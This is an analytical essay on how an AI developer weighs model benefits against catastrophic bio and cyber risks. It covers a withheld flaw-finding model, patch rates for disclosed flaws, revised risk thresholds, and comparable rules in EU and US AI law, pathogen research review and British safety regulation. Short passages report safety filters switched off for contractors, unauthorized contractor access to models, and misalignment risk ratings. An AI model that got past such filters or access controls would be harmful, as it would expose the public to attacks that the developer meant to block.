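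Anthropic has some of the numbers needed for a better comparison. thezvi reports that Anthropic estimates each group capable of developing a novel biological weapon has a 1–10% chance of attempting one much worse than COVID-19, and a 1–10% chance of succeeding if it tries. Anthropic puts the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. It considers an overall chance of 1 in 50 per decade high-end, and cites estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. thezvi thinks several of these figures are too low.

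Anthropic also notes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Suppose that means $200 billion a year. A chance of 1 in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year, but Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. The expected damage would then be about $400 billion a year. If Anthropic's models raised the chance by a twentieth, which is an invented figure, they would be responsible for $20 billion of expected damage a year. If the chance were 1 in 20,000 per decade instead of 1 in 50, that would fall to $50 million a year.

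The benefits listed in February could plausibly justify $50 million of expected damage a year, but Anthropic would need much better evidence of them to justify $20 billion. Although the exact results deserve little trust, even a rough calculation like this would show readers which estimate matters most and what new evidence should change Anthropic's mind.

### What the reviewers looked at

METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, a claim it based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. It also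 recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers.

This criticism was useful, and the reviewers were willing to disagree. But Anthropic doesn't weigh benefits in the section METR reviewed, and METR's review of the August report was also about automated research. As far as the published reviews show, nobody outside Anthropic has formally reviewed the cost-benefit test in either report.

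The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for such a review in August but hadn't when the report came out. Anthropic did have Mythos 5 check part of the draft against the company's internal messages, documents and code, and published the resulting criticisms. One was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment. Another passage disclosed that senior staff had argued for and against raising the misalignment rating. Publishing this was candid of Anthropic, but a company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, especially on whether the company should keep building models.

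The Next Web's article explains why Anthropic corrected one of its February ratings. From May 2025 to April 2026, a misapplied setting switched off Anthropic's biological filters for contractors who gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched for misuse and found none that was clearly concerning. Still, it had made the February determination, which depended on the risks being low, without knowing about this gap. An outside reviewer might also have missed the gap, but Anthropic's estimate of the benefits had no similar check.

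### Withholding Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It gave the launch partners in Project Glasswing and more than 40 other organisations access for defensive security work.

hugobowne, in *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a summary of the model's system card, is clear that the policy's requirements didn't drive the decision. Anthropic made a separate judgement about cyber risk. This is what one would expect, since the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic judged that the model had probably crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied the filters and access controls that go with it. It rated the catastrophic risks it assessed as low. As far as the policy was concerned, it could apparently have sold Mythos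 Preview to anyone with those safeguards switched on.

The policy did affect what Anthropic published. In a risk update issued under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic assessed the danger from misalignment as very low but higher than for previous models. It also warned that it would need to reduce risks faster to keep them low. This analysis covered what the model might do on its own, not what criminals might do with it, such as hack into hospitals.

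Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that it could pause development or take similar steps even when no rule required it. Anthropic said it made the change because readers had found the earlier wording unclear, and that it had always had this freedom, though the timing suggests a possible link to the announcement.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave two main reasons. First, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Second, similar capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely, and the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Anthropic called Project Glasswing an "urgent attempt" to use the capabilities for defence first.

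The first reason supports keeping the model from the public, and the second, a forecast about other companies' models, supports giving it to defenders quickly. Security experts generally agreed with the forecast. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, one warned of a time when every ransomware gang could find and exploit flaws at minimal cost. Cisco's chief security officer said AI had "crossed a threshold" that made protecting critical infrastructure much more urgent. Cisco had joined the Glasswing programme he was commenting on, which is a reason to give his endorsement somewhat less weight.

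Anthropic's restrictions did not prevent all unauthorized access. In April it learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data platform to access several of its models. They had been able to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and the contractors didn't obtain the weights. If Ferret's developer relied on the same approach, it would have to protect its contractors' accounts as carefully as its customers'.

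### Did defenders benefit?

The best evidence comes from Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to ship 271 additional Firefox fixes in April, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. The figure is from a marketing page, but it counts fixes that Mozilla released, and they protect anyone who updates Firefox.

Smaller open-source projects did less well. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97, or about 6%, that maintainers had patched. One of the patched flaws, in the widely used cryptography library wolfSSL, could have let an attacker forge the certificate for a fake bank website. In *Project Glasswing*, an update on the programme, Anthropic acknowledged that finding flaws had become much easier and that the bottleneck was now people's capacity to check, report and fix them.

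The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and thought it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws it had found. He also objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but less reason to withhold an independent comparison with other models.

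A patch rate of 6% after about six weeks suggests that volunteers can't be expected to match Mozilla, which has professional engineers and its own release system. It doesn't prove that the programme failed, because maintainers need time. Chmura expected attackers to exploit more flaws that were already known but unpatched, and every disclosure adds to these flaws until somebody writes and installs a fix. Anthropic could help by attaching a proposed patch to each disclosure.

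But the low patch rate is a good argument for withholding the model. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without cyber restrictions in April, anyone could have used it to search for the same flaws while maintainers were still working through their backlog.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June, Anthropic (2026) extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. A week later it released a new model in two forms, and in September it released successors to both.

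| Date | Models | What the public can do | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Nothing | Glasswing partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Use Fable 5, with most high-risk requests going to an older model | Invited Glasswing members, through Mythos 5 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Also search source code for flaws with Fable 5.1 | Vetted users of Mythos 5.1, initially in life sciences |

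Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that when someone makes a risky request about biology or cybersecurity, Anthropic blocks Fable 5's response and usually has the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. In the system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as far better than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. With its safeguards on, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks.

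This is a sensible way to separate the benefits. The public got a better model for programming and office work, while the cyber capabilities it could use stayed at roughly the level of a model Anthropic had already released. This still depends on how well the filters work, since an attacker who got past them would have a model slightly stronger than the one Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April.

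According to rud.is, Anthropic had held back general release until these safeguards were ready, so the safeguards were the main change between April and June. Defenders' readiness was probably not the main change, because less than three weeks before the launch, maintainers had patched only about 6% of the disclosed open-source flaws. Some freely available models, such as GLM 5.3, are as capable as Mythos 5 according to rud.is, but this is an opinion given without test results. If it is right, restricting Mythos 5 no longer protects people much. Anthropic has kept the restriction anyway, so it doesn't appear to base its releases on what rivals offer.

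Anthropic's written threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons came under similar pressure, and Anthropic revised it on 26 May, two weeks before the launch. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant groups, while the new one covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic then judged that Mythos 5 didn't cross the new threshold, although it thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Given that finding, the model would probably have crossed the old threshold.

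Anthropic might have had good reasons for the change, since a model can be helpful without removing the main obstacle to making a weapon. It also imposed biological filters so broad that thezvi calls them "draconian". He now expects Anthropic to act cautiously when a model is dangerous but below a threshold, and to change the threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer the company to honour its thresholds even when that seems unnecessary, particularly when a release is pending.

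### What changed by September

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes their cyber capabilities as the company's strongest so far. Yet Anthropic now lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, as it had already done with Claude Opus 5. In April, one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding Mythos Preview had been the number of flaws it could find.

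Anthropic discusses this in the card's executive summary, alongside the accuracy of its filters. It adopted a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, so the filters still block some harmless work. However, they make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It doesn't mention in the summary how many flaws defenders had fixed since April or what rivals' models could do.

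There is a reasonable case for the change. Maintainers need to find flaws in their own code, and many of them would never join a vetting programme. An attacker who finds a flaw must still turn it into a working exploit, and Fable 5.1 is supposed to refuse to help with the riskier steps. But the attacker could take the flaw to a model with fewer restrictions. The backlog of unpatched flaws is also as strong an objection to this change as it was to a wider release of Astra. Anthropic could have addressed it by publishing an updated patch rate with the decision.

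Anthropic took a more careful approach with Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests patches for people to review. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use the product, which runs on Mythos 5.1, without getting direct access to the model. A hospital can therefore benefit from the stronger model but can't prompt it to produce an attack. The product also puts more emphasis on fixing flaws, which is the hardest part for defenders.

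### Useful discretion or a gap in the policy?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi identifies flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. People who trust Anthropic's judgement can point to April as evidence that this flexibility worked and that the company didn't need a rule. Anthropic recognised a danger its policy hadn't anticipated, gave up two months of public sales, and got a valuable tool to at least some of the people who needed it. A threshold written in February might have used the wrong test, or forced Anthropic to keep the model from defenders as well.

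However, nobody could have held Anthropic to this decision if the company had chosen differently. If it had sold Mythos Preview to the public on 7 April to keep up with a competitor, an employee who objected would have had no cyber threshold to cite in a complaint. The company could still have published every document its policy required, and its explanation of the benefits could have waited for the August Risk Report.

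Anthropic also had discretion over when to end the restrictions. It didn't commit in its policy to a patch rate, a filter standard or a date that would decide when the public could use these capabilities. It relaxed one restriction after five months, and outsiders can't tell whether that was earlier or later than it had intended in April.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, but the company seems to think about this capability in terms of thresholds anyway. Discussing it in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that the project had taught it how to respond "when models cross important capability thresholds", and that it hoped to give defenders a permanent advantage.

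The case for discretion is sound, but it supports only Anthropic's freedom to be more cautious than its rules require. A cyber threshold would preserve that freedom, because Anthropic already reserves the right to hold back models in cases its commitments don't cover. The threshold would constrain the company only when it wanted to be less cautious. The lack of a threshold is therefore the more serious concern, even though the decision was a good one.

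A threshold would not fully solve the problem, since Anthropic could rewrite it shortly before a launch, as it did with its threshold for novel weapons. But Anthropic would then have to publish the change, and readers could compare the two versions. It could start with the standard that Fable 5 met in June, when the public version was no better at cyberattacks than a model already on sale. It could then require a published patch rate before relaxing that standard, so that the decision would take defenders' progress into account.

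## How AI law and other regulated fields weigh benefits against risks

Anthropic chose to count benefits in its Risk Reports, and it could stop when it next revises its policy. A law could require every developer to weigh benefits or forbid them all from doing so. The European Union and California already regulate the most advanced models, and New York will do so from January 2027. None of the three requires or forbids weighing benefits, but the European rules leave developers much less room to weigh them than the American ones do.

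Officials in other fields have dealt more directly with how to weigh benefits against risks. American reviewers of dangerous virus experiments had to decide whether the benefits justified the risks. British safety regulators limit the risk first, and consider the cost of further precautions only when the risk is below that limit.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that come with such models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way to do this. Companies that sign the code have less administrative work and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta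 refused.

A signatory defines tiers for each major risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Then it decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests missed something or attackers get around its safeguards. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and it may have to restrict or recall the model.

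Benefits don't appear in any of these steps. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so a model's value to medicine can't make its risk smaller. Each signatory chooses its own criteria for "acceptable" risk, so a company could try to include benefits among them. But it would have to justify how those criteria keep the risk acceptable, and the drafters wanted every measure interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Under those requirements, it would be hard to defend a rule that accepted a larger chance of disaster from a more useful model.

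Defensive use is easier to include, because it can affect the probability of harm. The drafters list the "offence-defence balance" as a possible source of systemic risk. If water utilities have patched the flaws that Ferret, the invented flaw-finding model, can exploit, an attack is less likely to succeed and the developer can lower its risk estimate. But the developer can't move Ferret to a lower tier if the tier depends only on the model's hacking skill. The risk estimate is a good place to count defence, provided that the developer has evidence of patches, not just an expectation of them.

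Benefits can also influence the choice of safeguards. The drafters encourage methods that reduce a risk while keeping useful capabilities, such as biosecurity measures that don't unduly weaken a model's ability to help with medicine. Their examples of safeguards include giving access only to vetted users and widening it gradually, and offering other people tools to mitigate the model's risks. A scanner that finds the flaws Ferret can exploit would count as such a tool, but a discount on chatbots for hospitals wouldn't, because it doesn't mitigate those risks.

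The Code also restricts comparisons with other companies' models. A developer can do a lighter assessment if its model is at least as safe as a reference model, but it must know the reference model about as well as one of its own. The reference model must also have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code. A competitor's recent model that skipped the full assessment would therefore not qualify. The security rule is looser. A developer needn't protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little.

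By signing the Code, Google partly closed a gap in Google DeepMind's clause on open weights. The Code requires a developer to protect a model until it publishes the weights, so Google couldn't use a planned release to justify dropping below the Code's level of security early. That level should at least stop a team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Google could still use its own clause to abandon any stronger protection it had recommended.

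Before a model goes on sale, the developer normally gives the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risk, explains how it made the decision, and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office sees the whole report except what national security law protects. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Anthropic's Risk Reports would be much more useful to outsiders if they also listed foreseeable conditions under which the risk-benefit determination would no longer hold.

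Much therefore depends on the AI Office's ability to challenge bad justifications. The experts who led the drafting wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that the Commission would struggle to hire capable enough people. If they are right, a developer could satisfy the procedure with a weak argument that nobody has time to examine.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) states in its opening findings that AI governance "should balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks". This principle is meant for policymakers, and the passages on developers' duties don't mention benefits.

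SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, and reviews whether those safeguards are adequate before deploying a model. The law doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks but doesn't prescribe particular standards.

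A company could therefore write that it will release any model whose benefits exceed its risks. It would then meet its legal duty to follow that rule by comparing the two and acting on the result. The law makes a good benefit clause more valuable, but it does little to improve a bad one. It also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because an attorney general can more easily prove that a company broke a numerical limit than that it misjudged whether benefits exceeded risks.

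Companies must also publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days of making it. A developer could therefore relax a limit, release Ferret the next day, and explain the change three weeks later.

California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Because the definition depends on the incident, a company can't subtract lives that the same model saves elsewhere. It also can't exclude dangerous information just because a rival's chatbot provides it. The definition excludes information only if it is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook.

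But the definition covers much less of the harm that defenders worry about. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a gang that directed Ferret through each step of an attack on a water utility would probably fall outside this part of the definition. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts even if people direct every step. The argument for defensive use is strongest in cybersecurity, where California's law leaves many decisions to the companies.

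The law may discourage some exaggerated claims, because it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Ferret's developer could break this rule by announcing that defenders had eliminated the risk of a major attack when it knew it had no evidence. It could probably exaggerate Ferret's benefits for office workers without breaking the rule, since that claim isn't about catastrophic risk.

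New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's SB 53 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires somewhat more detail than SB 53 but, like SB 53, doesn't mention benefits in the duties it imposes or set an acceptable level of risk. The penalty for a company that breaks its own framework is up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

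The earlier New York bill would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by considering how useful the activity is and how much it would cost to make it safer. A developer could therefore have raised Ferret's benefits, but a judge might have made the final decision, which the amended law leaves to the developer.

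| | EU Code | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the acceptable level of risk | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | The developer |
| Must it hold back a model that exceeds that level? | Yes | Only if its own framework requires this |
| Can benefits justify a risk? | Not mentioned, and difficult to reconcile with the rules | Not mentioned, but a developer can write its own clause |
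| Can defensive use lower the estimated risk? | Yes | Depends on the developer's method |
| Who sees the reasoning | The AI Office in nearly full form, the public at most in summary | The public, in summary and with redactions |

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will publish an annual report from 2028 and can recommend changes to the law. It could usefully recommend that the law require developers to publish their estimate of the benefits when they use those benefits to justify accepting a catastrophic risk.

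### What companies write for regulators

OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. In the introduction, OpenAI mentions the "significant benefits" of capable models. In the section on accepting risk, it considers the scale and probability of harm, the adequacy of its safeguards and a safety margin, but not benefits. If the residual risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI won't deploy the model until further safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk".

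This resembles OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which also mentions benefits in the introduction but not in the rules. But the legal document is stricter in two ways. First, it covers much smaller disasters, including any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An attack on a water supply that killed 200 people would count, although it would fall well short of the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. Second, the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards because a competitor has, while the legal document has no such clause. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards for that reason, it would still have to keep the risk within acceptable levels under the legal document.

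OpenAI doesn't define those levels. It describes three tiers of cyberattack capability without specifying which safeguards each tier requires, and it uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a tier. The AI Office may have a more detailed version. For a fuller account of who decides, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive or a designee accepts the residual risk. Unstated benefits could therefore affect the decision in the same way under both documents.

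SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with its legal framework, so breaking a rule that appears only in the separate Preparedness Framework may not itself violate the law. Falsely claiming to have followed that rule still could, because the law also bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

Anthropic also separates its legal and voluntary commitments. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy has no threshold. Cyber offence is also one of four risks that every signatory to the EU Code must assess.

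Because Anthropic signed the Code, it must find a model's systemic risks acceptable before selling the model in the EU. It could conclude in a Risk Report that the benefits justify the risks and still have to explain to the AI Office why the risk of a cyberattack was acceptable in itself. European law may therefore partly supply the limit that the Responsible Scaling Policy lacks, though Anthropic chooses the criteria for acceptable risk.

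METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how specific a compliance document based on the Code and SB 53 could be, although METR warns that its sample safeguards may be inadequate. A model reaches one of the cyber tiers when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer must then verify the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced attacking capabilities. Defenders can get access, but their needs don't change the tier or excuse an unacceptable risk.

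### American review of pathogen research

Some scientists alter viruses to learn which changes could make them spread between people. The results may help others prepare for a pandemic, but an accident could start one. The US government paused funding for some of this work in 2014. It ended the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens*.

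Under that framework, a funding agency such as the National Institutes of Health first reviewed the science. If the agency reasonably anticipated that the project would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen of this kind, it referred the proposal to a departmental group with expertise in fields such as biosafety, security, ethics and law. The group made a recommendation, and the agency then decided whether to fund the project and could attach conditions.

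The group had to consider whether the potential benefits to society justified the risks. It also asked whether the laboratory could work safely, whether the research was ethically justifiable, and whether a less risky method could answer the same question equally well. The last question is a useful limit because scientists can't use benefits to justify a dangerous experiment if they could get the same benefits more safely. But the framework set no maximum probability of a pandemic, so a large enough expected benefit could in principle justify any risk.

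An AI developer could copy two features of this procedure. First, the people proposing the experiment didn't make the final decision, whereas Anthropic's executives act as both applicants and funders when they approve a Risk Report. Second, the reviewers compared the project with its alternatives.

However, the department's group weighed risks and benefits only for projects that agencies referred to it. In a January 2023 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, criticised the department for not defining "reasonably anticipated" clearly enough. By then the group had reviewed only a handful of projects. An agency that read the phrase narrowly could decide not to refer a project, and the group would then never consider its risks or benefits.

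Benefits also influenced the definition. The department excluded pathogens that scientists enhanced during surveillance or vaccine development, presumably because that work is valuable. In 2023, the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended ending these blanket exclusions. The prospect of a vaccine is a good reason to approve an experiment, but it doesn't make the pathogen less dangerous. The same objection applies to an AI developer that classifies a model as below a risk threshold because defenders will use it.

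Outsiders could rarely check the results. In 2019 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected in the *Washington Post* that the government had approved experiments without publishing the reviews or naming the reviewers. They doubted that a secret process could justify a risk to the whole public. Some details of such research need to stay secret, but that doesn't explain why the government withheld its argument that the benefits were large.

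Before the 2017 framework, the government commissioned a very thorough study, more than 1,000 pages long, from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon modelled the risks of laboratory accidents numerically but assessed the benefits in words. It is easier to model how a virus escapes from a laboratory than to predict which vaccines an experiment will lead to. Anthropic's Risk Reports have a similar imbalance, and Gryphon's experience suggests that more effort alone might not remove it.

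In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, which gave scientists and their institutions more responsibility for identifying dangerous work and required written assessments of its risks and benefits. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in the meantime. The government evidently didn't trust case-by-case weighing enough to let the work continue while it rewrote the rules.

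### Britain's limit on tolerable risk

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had explained the phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a collapse in an underground road. An employer may omit a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

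The Health and Safety Executive, the main regulator, added limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggested that a yearly risk of death is generally intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. A risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the employer has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

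The regulator also proposed that an industrial site should have no more than a 1-in-5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people or more. California's SB 53 uses nearly the same number of casualties to define a catastrophe but doesn't set a maximum probability for one.

Suppose a chemical plant is within these limits, and a new valve is expected to prevent one death. In 2001 the regulator valued preventing a death at about £1 million. If the valve costs £1.5 million, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it, but the British rule would probably require it because the cost is only one and a half times the benefit. The regulator has no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, but its guidance mentions factors from a 1980s nuclear inquiry, ranging from 2 for low risks to the public to 10 for high ones.

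A chemical plant's benefits count for less than benefits do in pathogen research. They help explain why society tolerates any risk from chemical plants, so they influence where the regulator sets the limits. Once those limits are set, a plant that makes medicine normally has to meet the same ones as a plant that makes paint. However, the regulator does allow an intolerable activity to continue for "exceptional reasons".

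The company makes the first judgement, and the regulator can challenge it or stop the work. In a prosecution, the company has to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more. Most employers with at least five staff must record the main findings of their risk assessments. Operators of major chemical, offshore and nuclear sites must send the relevant regulator a much more detailed safety case or report.

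A long safety case can still be wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case to identify such dangers and show that the remaining risk was as low as reasonably practicable. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the work was incompetent and complacent. The people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI company that begins its assessment with a launch date in mind could easily make the same mistake of assuming its model is safe.

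The rule has also had critics who thought it too lenient. The European Commission took Britain to court, arguing that employers shouldn't escape responsibility because a precaution was expensive. The Commission lost in 2007 because it hadn't proved that the British rule broke EU law.

A bigger difficulty for AI is estimating the risk. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of thousands of valves, but no one has comparable records for AI-assisted pandemics. Anthropic's figures work out to an annual chance of roughly 1 in 500 to 1 in 200,000 that someone uses a novel biological weapon. A limit of 1 in 5,000 per year would fall inside that range, and someone would also have to estimate how much of the risk came from Anthropic's models. A numerical limit would still be useful because it would force a company to say which estimate it believed, but it wouldn't make the estimate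 reliable.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers, separate from the earlier ones for Ferret. Suppose Ferret's developer can release it to everyone or only to vetted defenders, and estimates the effects over one year.

General release would prevent 60 units of harm and cause 30, with 10 from ordinary crime and 20 from a 1-in-500 chance of a disaster that would do 10,000 units of harm (10,000 ÷ 500 = 20). Restricted access would prevent 45 units and cause 5, including 2 from a 1-in-5,000 chance of the same disaster. The developer also rules out any option with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster.

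| | General release | Vetted defenders only |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 60 | 45 |
| Expected harm caused | 30 | 5 |
| Net benefit | +30 | +40 |
| Net benefit if the harm prevented is halved | 0 | +17.5 |
| Chance of disaster | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Within the limit? | No | Yes |
| Within the limit if the harm prevented is halved? | No | Yes |

A developer that asks only whether the benefits of general release exceed the harm will release Ferret to everyone, because the net benefit is +30. If it also considers restricted access, it will choose that instead, because the net benefit is higher, at +40. If it applies the limit, it can't choose general release.

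If the benefit estimates are halved, general release only breaks even, so it no longer passes the simple test. Restricted access is still better, and its advantage grows from 10 units to 17.5 because general release has larger claimed benefits and so loses more from the halving. The limit gives the same result as before, since it doesn't use the benefit estimates.

The limit matters most when a developer is optimistic. If Ferret prevented twice as much harm as first estimated, general release would have a net benefit of +90 and restricted access +85. General release would then score higher, even though it still had a 1-in-500 chance of disaster. The two options would tie if the benefits were only about two-thirds higher than first estimated, and a developer with a product to sell could convince itself that they are.

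The American pathogen criteria might not have stopped general release either. Reviewers asked whether a safer alternative would work equally well, and restricted access fails a literal reading of that test because it prevents only three-quarters as much harm as general release. General release also has a positive net benefit, so a reviewer could conclude that its benefits justify its risks. For AI, it would be better to ask whether the extra benefit of the riskier option justifies its extra risk. Here, general release prevents 15 more units of harm than restricted access and causes 25 more.

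Under the British rule, restricted access would count as a precaution. It prevents 25 units of expected harm and gives up 15 units of protection, so the developer would have to adopt it. If the benefits doubled, the lost protection would be 30 units. That is more than 25 but hardly grossly disproportionate, so the rule might still require restricted access. This seems too strict if the 30 units are attacks on hospitals that defenders would have prevented. The rule favours safety because employers are tempted to save money at other people's expense. It would be fairer to weigh lost protection and added harm equally, and to apply the gross disproportion test only to the developer's lost revenue.

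The limit has its own weakness, because it depends entirely on the estimated chance of disaster. If the true chance under general release were 1 in 1,500, the expected harm would fall from 30 units to about 17. General release would then be within the limit, with a net benefit of about +43, slightly better than restricted access. A developer that wanted to release Ferret could bring general release within the limit by changing this one number, without exaggerating the benefits. The EU Code's safety margin is a partial defence. If the developer had to assume that each disaster was three times as likely as it estimated, an estimate of 1 in 1,500 would become 1 in 500 and general release would fail again, while restricted access would still pass at about 1 in 1,700.
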